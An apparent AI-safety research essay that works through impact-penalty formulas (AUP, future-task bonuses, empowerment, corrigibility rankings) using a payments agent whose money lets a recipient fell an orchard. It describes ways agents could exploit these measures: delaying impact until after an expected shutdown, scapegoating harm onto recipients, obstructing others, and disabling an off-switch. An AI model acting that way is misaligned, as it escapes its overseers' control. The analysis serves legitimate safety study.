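λ × max(V_R(after a) − V_R(after ∅), 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

The numerator is how much better the agent could do at its own goal after action a than after doing nothing for a step. It leaves out immediate reward, because Turner wanted to penalize growing ability, not the earning of reward. It also leaves out losses, so that the agent isn't penalized for using up an opportunity. The denominator is how much the agent gives up by doing nothing for one step and acting optimally afterwards. If that is zero, doing nothing is the best choice and the agent does nothing.

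Suppose an agent earns 1 for every step on which the orchard is gone, and the recipient fells it n steps after the payment goes through. In the orchard example's units, V_R is γⁿ after the payment and γⁿ⁺¹ if the agent waits in H, so paying raises V_R by γⁿ(1 − γ). The agent loses γⁿ⁺¹(1 − γ) by waiting a step before paying. Dividing the rise in V_R by this loss gives 1/γ, so the penalty is λ/γ, or 1.01λ, for any n.

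That is an improvement in one respect, because this penalty does not shrink with delay, whereas the loss on "standing" nearly vanished at 500 steps. The agent's total discounted reward for the felling still falls, from 89.5 at a delay of ten steps to 0.65 at 500. The agent therefore pays for a felling ten steps away at any λ below 88.6, but for one 500 steps away only at a λ below 0.64.

The constant is also 1/γ outside the orchard example, for any action that best serves the agent's goal and brings its reward only later, as long as acting and waiting give the same reward in the meantime. The table applies the formula to four payments.

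| What the agent earns reward for | Payment | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Felled orchard | To the recipient who fells it | 1.01λ |
| Felled orchard | To somebody who leaves the money in a drawer | 0 |
| Delivered paper clips | To a supplier who delivers them later | 1.01λ |
| Making one payment, with the reward at once | To the recipient who fells the orchard | 0 |

An agent that loses money carelessly incurs no penalty, because the loss makes it worse at its own goal and the formula ignores such losses. The agent would not choose to lose the money if it understood what would happen, but the penalty gives it no additional reason to be careful. The last row is more troubling because it describes an ordinary payments agent, which earns its reward when a transfer goes through. After that it can earn no more, so its measured ability falls and it incurs no penalty. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher,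 raised the underlying issue when Turner published the formula, which is that leaving out immediate reward is safe only if pursuing immediate reward is safe.

Krakovna objected that this version cannot prevent side effects even in principle, whereas AUP with random rewards can do so by penalizing losses. In Krakovna's example, an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory accidentally lets one escape. This version penalizes the AI for reading biology textbooks, but not for causing a pandemic that doesn't make it better at designing viruses. Likewise, in the table above, giving the money to someone who leaves it in a drawer incurs no penalty, while ordering paper clips incurs a penalty of 1.01λ.

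Krakovna also thought that setting the penalty against the agent's own goal would tend to produce an agent that either does nothing or simply pursues its reward, depending on λ. The paper-clip row gives this some support, because when the felled orchard and the paper clips are worth the same total reward, any λ that deters the agent from paying for either deters it from paying for both.

Turner replied that the proposal was aimed at superintelligent systems, for which seeking power might be the main route to catastrophe. He argued that a system clever enough to be dangerous would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would realize that breaking them gets it into trouble. Leaving such damage to human oversight seems reasonable if people find out about it. With an irrevocable payment, they may find out only when the trees are down, after the agent has been rewarded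 for a correctly settled transfer.

There is little experimental evidence either way. Krakovna pointed out that Turner had tested the new formula only in the off-switch gridworld. It did better there than the one-step version with auxiliary rewards, disabling the switch only at a λ of 0.125 or lower, compared with 1 or lower. Armstrong's objection about doing nothing still applies to the new formula, because an agent that has created a helper can stay idle for good and incur no further penalty. Turner accepted that the problem's persistence through every other revision was evidence that it is harder than the others, though not strong evidence that it is fatal.

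### Recipients who might do either

In practice, the payer will often have to guess what the recipient will do, though so far we have assumed it knows. A comment on Armstrong's summary of the results, *Subagents and impact measures*, notes that a real-world agent can only limit changes in its beliefs about what it can reach.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds this into AUP. For each auxiliary reward, it averages the expected value over the states the agent thinks possible, before and after the action, and then takes the absolute difference between the two averages. Because the averaging comes first, possible gains and losses within the same auxiliary reward can cancel.

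Suppose the recipient is equally likely to plant ten trees or fell ten, in either case ten steps after receiving the money. The number of trees will certainly change, but its expected value will not. An auxiliary reward for the number of trees therefore registers 0. A reward for having the same number as today registers 0.904, because that number will last for only ten more steps. Rewards for having more trees than today, or fewer, each change by less than 0.005, because the payer could have made the same gamble a step later, and paying now only brings the possible planting or felling one step nearer.

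If the designer made the penalty track only whether the orchard has trees, it would not register a payment that is bound to alter the orchard. If the penalty tracked the number of trees, it would be heavy, but it would be just as heavy if the recipient were certain to plant. The planted orchard raised the same problem, but here the payer also doesn't know how the orchard will turn out.

The penalty also depends on whether the payer can find out the recipient's plan. Suppose it can ask before paying, which takes one step, and the answer is always truthful. An agent that wanted as many trees as possible would ask, pay if the answer was "planting", and keep its money otherwise. This option is worth 10 × ½ × γ¹², or 4.43 trees, in H. Paying without asking gives it up, so the reward for the number of trees now falls by 4.43 instead of 0. The penalty on paying without asking is therefore larger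 when the payer's model includes a chance to ask, and an agent whose designer never gave it a way to ask incurs no penalty.

The alternative is to compare the possible outcomes one by one and then average the differences. The payment would then register a difference of ten trees once the recipient had acted, whichever way the recipient chose. But Armstrong points out that in a world with chance events, this comparison mixes impact with randomness. Suppose somebody else has already paid the recipient, and the agent does nothing. If the recipient's choice is drawn separately for the actual world and the baseline, the two agree half of the time and differ by 20 trees the other half. The average difference is again ten, so the idle agent looks as harmful as the one that paid.

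Naiff and Goel argue that an impact measure should count only predictable effects. Lifting a finger could affect the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born, and it is sensible for an agent to ignore such effects. Applied to payments, however, the rule favours recipients the payer knows little about, because the possible effects of paying them can be opposite and average out to no predicted change. An agent may therefore be penalised less for paying a stranger than for paying a known logging company, though the stranger may well be a logger.

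### Clinginess and scapegoating

A designer could try to avoid these difficulties by deciding which effects belong to the payer and which to the recipient. But this runs into the trade-off that led Turner to AUP, between agents that try to stop other people from having effects (clinginess) and agents that get other people to cause them (scapegoating).

An agent becomes clingy if its penalty covers everything that would not have happened had it done nothing. It is then penalized for all reactions to its actions, however freely people choose them, so it has a reason to limit what people can do. A company's agent that pays wages would be penalized for what the staff buy with them. If the penalty keeps accumulating after the payment, as it does with the never-acted baseline, the agent gains from obstructing the recipient, like the payer that blocked the track to the orchard. The agents that took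 sushi off a conveyor belt in the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues were clingy for a simpler reason. Their penalty measured change from the world's starting state, so they interfered with an event they had not caused.

Turner tried to remove clinginess by simulating what other people would do if they had seen the agent act but the agent had actually done nothing. Effects that still occurred would be attributed to those people. The method fails when the agent's action makes the other person's action possible. For example, if the agent pushes a vase to the left and a person then breaks it, the person may only have been able to reach it because of the push. Payments raise the same problem, because a recipient often could not have acted without the money. To address this failure, Turner refined the method to go through the plan one action at a time, so that the agent would not be held responsible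 for the person's decision.

The refinement made scapegoating possible, because an agent that is not penalized for other people's choices can threaten someone into doing the work. Turner could not see how to distinguish such a threat from an innocent act that somebody happens to respond to, except by judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. A payment for felling falls between the two, since the recipient is free to refuse but the payer has bought the result.

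In the orchard example, the average change over the three auxiliary rewards is 0.305 for a payer with 1,000 sums if the recipient's act counts. If only the lost money counts, the average is 0.0003, the same as for a gift that stays in a drawer.

Turner later argued that AUP escapes the trade-off. The agent has no reason to stop people from doing things, because its baseline moves along with the world and doing nothing never brings a penalty. It also can't avoid a penalty by having someone else do the damage, because the penalty includes other people's predicted reactions at the moment the agent acts. The argument holds for the irrevocable orchard payment, where the payer bears the full penalty for the felling and gains nothing by interfering afterwards, but only if the forecast is accurate and an auxiliary reward concerns the orchard. It does not cover the gardener with the unused saw.

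Some researchers doubt that a simple impact formula can work without a notion of responsibility. In a comment on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, one reader asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on many things, including Carl's age, and the reader expected that impact measures for complex environments would need to include such details. Turner disagreed and called responsibility a "red herring" in impact measurement. The same reader also considered penalizing the agent for how attainable a goal is, instead of for how much its own action changed this. The reader noticed that the agent would then want to stop people from becoming too good at the goal. If the goal were "felled", the agent would have a reason to keep money away from loggers.

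The two kinds of influence can at least be measured separately in some settings. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) splits the effect of an action into a part that passes through the later choices of all agents and a part that passes through changes in the environment. In one simulated case, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient for sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overruled the assistant at the tenth step and given a different treatment, the estimated probability of success would have been 82 per cent. About 45.6 per cent of this effect came from the later choices the clinician and the assistant would have made, and 54.4 per cent from the effect on the patient's condition.

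For the orchard payment, such a split would attribute the loss of the trees to the recipient's choice and the loss of the money to the transfer. A designer could then count only a fraction of the recipient's part. At one half, the rich payer's average change would be 0.153. However, the method needs a causal model of the people involved, and it explains an outcome that has already occurred, whereas a penalty has to work before the agent pays. Triantafyllou and colleagues also have to assume something about how chance enters the process, because different models can fit the same observations but imply different things about what would have happened otherwise.

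## Shutdown before the money is spent

So far the payer could look ahead as far as its discount factor allowed, but many agents will not run that long. A company may start an agent to settle one batch of invoices and stop it the same afternoon, while the recipients spend the money over months. If the agent's model predicts that shutdown, the attainable-utility penalty leaves out whatever happens afterwards.

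### How the trees drop out of the comparison

Attainable utility is what an agent could still collect, and an agent that has been shut down collects nothing. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner builds this into the definition. After deactivation, the environment returns only blank observations, which every auxiliary goal scores as 0. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown the same way.

Suppose the agent in the orchard example knows that somebody will shut it down after five counted steps, whatever it does. The state right after the payment and the next four still bring reward, but later states bring none. The recipient still fells the trees on the usual day. The orchard figures in this section are new calculations from the published formulas.

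If the agent keeps its money, "purse" and "standing" are each worth 1 − 0.99⁵, or 0.049, instead of 1. "Felled" is worth 0, because the trees would still be up at shutdown even if the agent paid at once. After the payment, "purse" is worth 0 and the other two are unchanged, so the average penalty is 0.016 instead of 0.638.

Dividing by the total attainable utility, as AUP does with SCALE, partly repairs this, because the expected shutdown shrinks the total too. The changes add up to 0.049 and the values in H to 0.098, a ratio of 0.50, compared with 0.66 without shutdown. (AUP's own Q-values give 0.41 because they also count the step in which the agent makes the payment, when it still holds the money.) All of the 0.50 comes from the purse. If "standing" is the only auxiliary reward, the penalty falls from 0.904 to 0, and no scaling can raise it. For the payer with 1,000 sums, the ratio falls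 from 0.316 to 0.0005.

| Counted steps before shutdown | Loss on "purse" | Loss on "standing" | Average penalty | Divided by total attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.182 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.538 | 0.394 | 0.66 |
| No shutdown | 1 | 0.904 | 0.638 | 0.66 |

The penalty registers the felling only if the agent expects to be running when it happens, so the agent has a reason to wait. With 20 steps left, it can cut the average penalty from 0.093 to 0.032 by paying when ten remain, and it loses only about a tenth of its discounted task reward by waiting. Turner listed a similar flaw in the 2018 proposal, which measures impact within a fixed period called an epoch. The formula captures less and less long-term impact as the end of the epoch approaches, and Turner asked how far agents would hold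 back their actions because of this.

Turner also worried that an agent might deliberately delay its impact until the epoch was over. The suggested remedy was to penalize any action that does not improve the agent's prospects of achieving its own goal compared with doing nothing. This would penalize an agent for asking the recipient, for no task-related reason, to leave the trees until next month, but not for making a payment the task requires to a recipient who happens to be slow.

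Inaction rollouts do not help either. They worked in the off-switch experiments because only one simulated path ended in shutdown, but here both do. If the agent compares auxiliary values nine steps ahead, as in those experiments, the values are zero on both paths and even the lost money is not penalized. With the discounted sum from the relative reachability paper, the loss on "purse" shrinks from 0.049 to 0.0015, and the loss on "standing" is still 0.

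This matters even if the agent isn't certain of the shutdown. With a 95 per cent chance of shutdown after five steps, the average penalty is 0.047, and the loss on "standing" is 0.904 times the remaining 5 per cent, or 0.045.

The result is very different if the shutdown is a response to the payment. Suppose the overseers leave the agent running while it keeps its money but stop it five counted steps after any payment. "Purse" then falls from 1 to 0 and "standing" from 1 to 0.049, and the average penalty is 0.650. Turner counted on this effect and called it an approval incentive. If people shut an agent down only when they see bad behaviour, it will avoid things they would object to, unless it is nearly sure they won't find out. For payments, though, the incentive doesn't distinguish harmful uses of the money from harmless ones. The penalty measures how much the agent loses by being stopped,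 so it is also 0.650 if the recipient leaves the money in a drawer.

### Turner's position in 2018

When proposing AUP, Turner listed "shutdown-safe" among the properties of a good impact measure, meaning that the measure should penalize plans that would have a high impact if somebody disabled the agent partway through. Turner's example was juggling bombs, which should hardly count as low-impact if that depends on the juggler continuing. Making a refundable payment with the intention of recalling it is such a plan, because if the agent is shut down before the recall, the recipient remains free to fell the orchard.

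Turner argued that AUP has this property because standby and shutdown have similar effects on the outside world. The long-term penalty is already calculated as if the agent acts and then does nothing for a long time, so disabling the agent should add no further impact. This argument holds for the refundable payment if the shutdown comes as a surprise, because the rollout already includes the lapsed refund and the felling, which gave the earlier penalty of 0.636.

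If the agent expects the shutdown, the argument holds for the state of the world but not for the impact measurement, which gives the felling a weight of zero. An idle agent and a deactivated one leave the orchard in the same condition, but only the idle one could still collect auxiliary rewards.

The formula makes it awkward to carry out plans that have a low impact overall but a high-impact beginning. Turner asked whether another formula could avoid this and still be shutdown-safe. A plan to pay and then recall the money shows why this is difficult. If the rollout includes the agent recalling the money, the penalty is almost nothing, but the trees will still fall if somebody unexpectedly disables the agent first.

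Turner's formula divides each penalty by an impact unit, which is the penalty for some small reference action, such as making one paper clip. If the unit is zero, every action except the no-op gets a penalty of 1.01. The agent can never gain more than 1 from its goal, so it does nothing. Turner's lemma applies this to an agent that is certain it will be shut down before the epoch ends, whatever it does. All its long-term penalties are zero, including the reference action's, so the impact unit is zero and the agent does nothing.

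The lemma would therefore stop the agent with five steps left from paying for the felling, which is the right result, but only because it stops every other action too. Turner suggested an epoch of perhaps 100 years, and an agent whose owners are certain to retire it within that time would never start work. The rule also applies only if shutdown is certain. If the chance of shutdown is 99.9 per cent, the impact unit is no longer exactly zero and the agent is free to act. The average penalty for the orchard payment is then 0.017, of which the trees contribute 0.0003.

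Doing nothing can be the wrong response when money is already on its way. If the agent has made a refundable payment and then learns that shutdown is certain, the lemma implies that it won't recall the money, because recalling it is an action.

Turner noted that an agent's existing operations do not necessarily stop when the agent does, and left open whether this is a problem in practice and whether an impact measure should be expected to deal with it. This is the only part of Turner's discussion that covers an irrevocable payment already made. The shutdown-safe property concerns plans that become dangerous when interrupted, and interrupting the payer does not affect the felling. The lemma can only restrain an agent that has not yet paid. Turner did not claim that AUP was already safe for very advanced systems.

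Turner also left open how an agent should reason about being shut off and later reactivated. A purchasing agent may stop after every batch and start again the next morning. If its designer models each stop as a shutdown, the agent treats money it will need the next morning as worthless once it stops.

### Rewards that continue after shutdown

A designer could instead let the auxiliary rewards continue to count after shutdown. If all three did, the penalty for the orchard payment would return to 0.638 however soon the shutdown came. But counting the rewards as zero after shutdown discourages the agent from disabling its off-switch. In Turner's example, the agent expects with 95 per cent probability that a person will switch it off, and it has three auxiliary rewards, one for each square it could stand on. Disabling the switch incurs a penalty of 0.95, because in 95 per cent of cases it raises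 each of the three values from 0 to 1. In the orchard example, if every reward continued after shutdown, disabling the switch would change none of the values and incur no penalty.

The designer could choose separately for each reward whether it ends at shutdown. Suppose "purse" ends with the agent, while "standing" and "felled" continue. With shutdown due after five steps, the orchard payment has an average penalty of 0.321, nearly all of it for the trees. Permanently disabling the switch has a penalty of 0.317, all of it for the purse. This division seems sensible, because money is useful to an agent only while it runs, but an orchard matters to people either way. The designer still has to know which rewards concern the agent and which concern the world, so random auxiliary rewards would not be enough.

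### Ranking the off-switch above impact

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi separates the off-switch from the impact penalty by giving the agent five scores. In order of priority, they reward deference to a person, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, low impact and success at the task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with the weights so far apart that success at the task can never make up for a worse score on any of the other four.

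Nayebi studies an off-switch game in which an assistant can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or turn the assistant off. Nayebi proved that the best policy under these scores is always to propose and wait. Under this policy, the assistant also leaves the switch alone, sends only true messages and keeps its impact penalty as low as possible before it considers the task. For an agent that pays bills, this means a person approves each payment before the money moves.

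The 2026 version of the paper states that the environment keeps changing after the agent is off, so its auxiliary rewards can refer to trees that fall later. But the penalty measures changes only one step ahead. In the orchard example, "purse" falls from 1 to 0 and the other two scores do not change, because the trees are still standing. The penalty is 0.333 whether or not the agent is shut down and whether or not the trees are later felled. For the penalty to register the felling, the designer would have to supply a score that depends on future states, such as whether the orchard will be standing ten steps from now.

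This weakens one of the framework's safeguards. Nayebi relies on the impact score to block statements that are true but steer people towards irreversible outcomes. An agent could truthfully ask for approval to pay a land contractor and not mention the trees. The impact score would be the same as if the contractor left the money in a drawer, so it would give the agent no reason to mention them.

Nayebi's result that the agent waits requires very little of the person, who may be poorly informed and make mistakes. The result that people benefit requires much more, because the person must turn the agent off whenever the proposed action is worse in expectation than shutdown, and immediate shutdown must not be harmful on average. Nayebi shows that the first of these conditions matters with an example in which the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The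 agent behaves as it should, but the result is still −2. An overseer who approves every invoice without checking it is in the same position.

The recipient of a payment has no such role. Like everyone else except agents that the assistant starts, the recipient is part of the environment, which the theorems describe only by the probabilities of its next states. Protection against a harmful recipient therefore depends on whether the overseer foresees what the recipient will do.

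For ordinary payments, the theorems are stricter than the ranking itself because they count any impact penalty above zero as a failure, even if a person approved the action. Very small penalties also require a very large weight on impact. A payer with 1,000 sums incurs a penalty of 0.00033, so if task utility lies between −1 and 1, the weight on impact must be more than 6,000 times the weight on the task.

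Nayebi suggests two ways to handle small penalties. One rounds every penalty up to the next multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.01, the rich agent's payment has a penalty of 0.01, and the required ratio of weights falls to 200. The other ignores penalties below a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.01 the same payment has no penalty. The threshold seems better suited to an agent that pays bills all day, but it would also exempt the payment for the felling unless the score accounts for later effects.

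The guarantees for longer interactions depend on the discount factor, γ. The proof in the 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* requires the gaps between weights to outweigh everything that could happen in later rounds. Adjusting the weights can achieve this only if γ is below one half, and in some cases below one third. For higher values, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards, which means capping their size. At the γ of 0.99 used for the orchard, the required gap is about 99 times the largest that the weights allow. At a γ of one third, anything ten steps away is discounted to about 0.00002 of its value, so a felling ten steps later would barely affect the agent's decision.

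Deference also applies when the overseer presses the switch during a payment's refund window. The agent shuts down at once, as the ranking requires, and can no longer recall the money. An overseer who wants it back has to order the recall before pressing the switch.

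## Penalties that count other people's options

An agent gets no reward after shutdown, so a penalty based on its own attainable utility misses an orchard felled later. But a neighbour who enjoyed the trees loses them whether or not the agent is still running. Several researchers have proposed measuring what other people can still get or do, instead of what the agent can. This solves the shutdown problem for the orchard payment, but the designer then has to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

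### The payer's next tasks

Krakovna and colleagues took a step in this direction in 2020 by asking why side effects matter at all. Their answer was that somebody may want something else done in the same place afterwards. As Krakovna explained on AXRP, a broken vase would not matter in a room that nobody was going to use again, but it does if somebody later wants flowers in it. The agent therefore gets a bonus for how well it could do a later task that it doesn't know yet:

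bonus(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the later task is i, and in the experiments every state is equally likely to be the goal. V_i(s) measures how reachable that goal is from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, because 1 − γ represents the chance that the current task stops at any given step.

On its own, this bonus would create an interference incentive, as the starting-state baseline does. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate a reference agent that did nothing during the current task. A later task counts toward the bonus only once both agents have reached its goal, so the real agent earns nothing for preserving an option that would have vanished anyway. In a world without chance events, the incentives then match those of relative reachability with the never-acted baseline.

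The orchard figures here are again new calculations from the published formulas. The payment lowers the bonus by 0.083β if the payer's task ends once the money has arrived, and by 0.872β if the task ends after the felling. The loss remains after shutdown as long as whoever does the next job has the same abilities as the payer.

In the gridworlds, an agent earned 1 for each goal or coin it reached, and could reach them faster by breaking a vase or pushing boxes into places it could not retrieve them from. The experiments used the largest β that still let the agent finish its task. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. "Reversibility" is a simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state.

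| Bonus | Takes a diner's sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, reference agent, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network, which estimates the values, handled that world, but the agent still trapped about one box per episode. A purchasing agent faces far more possible states, so the approximate results are the better guide.

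*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) points out that all the later tasks are the agent's own. If the payer's company never needs the orchard, the formula leaves out a neighbour who looks at it every morning.

### A neighbour who likes the trees

Alamdari and colleagues replace the agent's own prospects with other people's. They assume that the agent works alone until its task ends and that other people then act in whatever state it has left behind. On reaching its final state s′, the agent receives

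α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

Each value function V gives the future reward a person can expect from a state, and P(V) is the probability of that function. The functions can represent different people or several guesses about one person. The numbers α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls caring coefficients, set how much the agent's own reward and other people's rewards count.

Suppose the neighbour gets a reward of 1 for every step on which the orchard stands. In the orchard example's units, the neighbour's value is 1 if the payer finishes its task in H and 0.096 if it finishes in P10, a loss of 0.904. This equals the payer's own loss on "standing", but the neighbour's loss remains even if the payer expects to be shut down, because the neighbour goes on living next to the orchard.

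If the payer earns 0.5 for making the payment and α₁ is 1, it refuses to pay once α₂ exceeds 0.56. Delay weakens the effect, as it did for "standing", so a designer would want to choose a discount factor for the neighbour that suits a person rather than a program.

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rewards in Craft-World, a grid on which two agents each have to make a box and must share the only key to the factory. In one version, both agents move at the same time, and at every step the first receives its own reward plus α₂ times the second's. An agent loses 1 for each step and 100 if it cannot finish.

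| α₂ | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the other go first | −33 | −25 |

A very small coefficient is enough here because one extra step saves the other agent 90 points. But the experiment is weak evidence that an agent could treat strangers well, because the second agent followed fixed rules and the researchers supplied its rewards.

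If the value functions are negative, an agent can avoid the penalty by never finishing its task, just as a purchasing agent could leave an account open to delay it. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and the agent is able to finish. The proof does not cover an agent that discounts the future, like the one in the orchard example.

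### Counting the recipient as well

The recipient wanted the land cleared, so its value is 0 if the payer keeps its money and the trees stand, and 0.904 if the payer pays. The recipient gains as much as the neighbour loses.

*Be Considerate* gives several rules for combining such changes. A plain sum adds everyone's values. A worst-case rule uses only the lowest value. A decrease-only rule replaces each V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so a gain earns nothing. The usual version of AUP uses another rule, which penalizes every change. The table gives each person a probability of one half and leaves out the factors γ and α₂. For comparison, it includes a gift whose recipient instead mends a roof ten steps later, taking nothing from the neighbour.

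| Rule | Payment for felling | Gift for mending a roof |
|---|---|---|
| Every change counts | penalty of 0.904 | penalty of 0.452 |
| Only decreases count | penalty of 0.452 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 0 | bonus of 0.452 |
| Worst-off person | bonus of 0.096 | bonus of 0.904 |

Penalizing every change gives the recipient's gain a weight of minus one, so the agent is penalized for helping someone mend a roof. Penalizing the agent's own gains is easier to justify, because an agent that gains abilities may be escaping control, a danger that a recipient with a mended roof doesn't pose.

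The plain sum gives the gain a weight of plus one, so the felling doesn't show up in the total at all. If a second person also wanted the land cleared, the payment would earn a bonus of 0.301. The decrease-only rule gives gains no weight, which seems closest to what people expect of a penalty for harm, but it means no number of beneficiaries can make up for one neighbour's loss. The worst-case rule counts only whoever has least, which is the recipient at 0 before the payment and the neighbour at 0.096 after it. Because the lowest value rises, the rule favours felling.

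The decrease-only rule also depends on how the designer groups people. If one value function represents the whole village, the neighbour's loss and the recipient's gain cancel out, and the penalty is 0. Alamdari and colleagues note that an agent might still cause harm and do just enough good to balance it.

The same disagreement arises with a doll that several agents want to play with, each entering the grid from a different side. Under the plain sum, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst-case rule, it shortens the longest walk to the doll. Under the decrease-only rule, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would put it farther from one of the others.

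A designer can also give each person a separate coefficient. In another example, an agent's shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever anyone walks through. The agent crosses the garden if the owner's coefficient is 0 and walks around it if the coefficient is 1. If the coefficient is 10, the agent gives up 50 to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. A payer with a similarly high coefficient for the neighbour would have a reason to obstruct other people's felling as well as to refuse to fund it.

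### Counting choices instead of satisfaction

The calculations so far require the designer to know that the neighbour likes trees. Other researchers try to avoid this requirement by measuring how much people can influence, whatever they want.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study what an assistant does to a bystander while helping its user. They use a quantity called empowerment:

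E = I(next H actions; state after H steps)

I denotes mutual information, which measures how far a person's actions determine the state that follows. E is high when different actions lead to different states and 0 when every action leads to the same state. The bystander's loss is the discounted sum of E under a reference assistant minus the discounted sum under the trained one.

Their 400 randomly generated worlds were 5-by-5 grids with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. H was 3, and the reference assistant acted at random. The assistant never received a reward for affecting the bystander, but it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on its abilities and training. Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, with 96 per cent when the assistant worked towards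 the goal it inferred for the user and 27 per cent when it maximized the user's empowerment. These percentages don't measure how much empowerment the bystander lost.

In some worlds the assistant harmed the bystander by failing to act. The bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed the corner. Letting a refund lapse is a similar omission.

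Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to maximize the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 worlds where helping only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment, this raised it in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward. They say there is no ground truth about whom to put first.

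Krakovna and colleagues had considered empowerment for the agent itself and found that swapping one option for another can leave it unchanged, because it measures how much control somebody has and not what they control. In their example, an agent removes one thing and supplies another, such as a vase in place of sushi. The equivalent for the orchard would be a payment that replaces the trees with a tennis court.

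Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count goals. For each person h and each possible goal g, C is the probability that the person attains g, discounted for delay. They then define

power of one person: I_h = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over goals

power of everybody: P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h), summed over people

A person who can be certain of achieving whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power, so a choice between two things is 1 bit. ζ must be above 1, which favours reliable options over gambles, and the suggested value is 2. ξ sets how strongly the total favours the least powerful people. Another formula combines P over time and uncertain futures.

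These forms are derived from axioms. One axiom requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raise the total. Another requires that some losses be too large for an equally powerful person's gain to make up. With ξ = 1, if one person drops from 1 bit to 0, no gain by one other person who starts at 1 bit can offset the loss. In general, the combined gains of k such people cannot offset the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, so a larger ξ gives stronger protection.

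Suppose the neighbour can either walk in the orchard or stay at home, which is 1 bit, and the recipient also has 1 bit. The sum in the formula is ½ + ½, so P is 0. After the felling, the neighbour has 0 bits. If the payment raises the recipient to 2 bits, P falls to −0.32. If it raises the recipient to 10 bits, or 1,024 options, P falls only to −0.0014. P stays below 0 however much the recipient gains, as the axiom requires, but the penalty shrinks as the gain grows.

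The agent is less reluctant to pay when the recipient ends up with more bits of power. Heitzig and Potham don't want the agent to maximize strictly, in case the formula misses something important about power, so it still chooses worse actions, but with lower probability. With the settings from their earlier gridworld experiment, and treating both outcomes as immediate and permanent, an agent choosing between paying and refusing would refuse 77 per cent of the time if the recipient ends up with 2 bits. If the recipient ends up with 10 bits, it would refuse 50.1 per cent of the time, so its choice would be almost random.

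That experiment comes from *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025). A person stood behind a locked door, and the agent did not know which square the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is encouraging for an agent that never guesses at goals, but the environment had only one person, so the experiment could not test how the agent trades one person's power against another's.

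The measure needs no knowledge of what people want, so it can leave out losses they care about. Suppose the neighbour cannot enter the orchard and only enjoys the view. The neighbour then has no choice to make before or after the felling, so their power is 0 bits both times. The measure therefore does not include the loss of 0.904, because the neighbour liked the view but had no decision to make about it. Empowerment gives the same result.

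Heitzig and Potham propose P as something for the agent to increase, not as a penalty. An agent dividing money between two people would then usually split it equally. For example, if each of ten sums is worth 1 bit to whoever holds it, an equal split gives a total of 4 bits, and giving everything to one person gives about 0. A company's payments agent with this objective would have a reason to give the company's money to poorer suppliers. The agent would also usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if the button were pressed. The designer could instead require only that long-term power not fall below its starting value. This is closer to an impact penalty, but Heitzig and Potham warn that there may be no course of action that satisfies the rule.

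Their objective does favour caution about irreversible acts. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, carrying it out at once gives them what they want with a discounted probability of 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.964, but asking for a second lowers it slightly, to 0.958, because of the delay.

### How much of the effect passes through the recipient

A designer might want to count harm that the recipient chooses to do less heavily than harm the payer does directly, although this invites the scapegoating described earlier. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, define the share that passes through chosen people by comparing imagined worlds. In the orchard example there are three:

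- the paid world, in which the payer pays and everyone responds
- the unpaid world, in which the payer keeps its money
- the mixed world, in which the payer keeps its money but the recipient does whatever they would have done in the paid world

The effect through the recipient is the outcome in the mixed world minus the outcome in the unpaid world. If the outcome is the neighbour's value, it is 0.096 in the paid world and 1 in the unpaid world.

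If the recipient owns a saw and the money only persuades them to use it, the trees fall in the mixed world too, and the effect through the recipient is −0.904, the whole loss. If the recipient needs the money to hire a saw, they have no saw in the mixed world and the trees stand, so the effect is 0. If the recipient has an old saw that works half the time, the mixed world is worth 0.548 on average, and the effect is −0.452.

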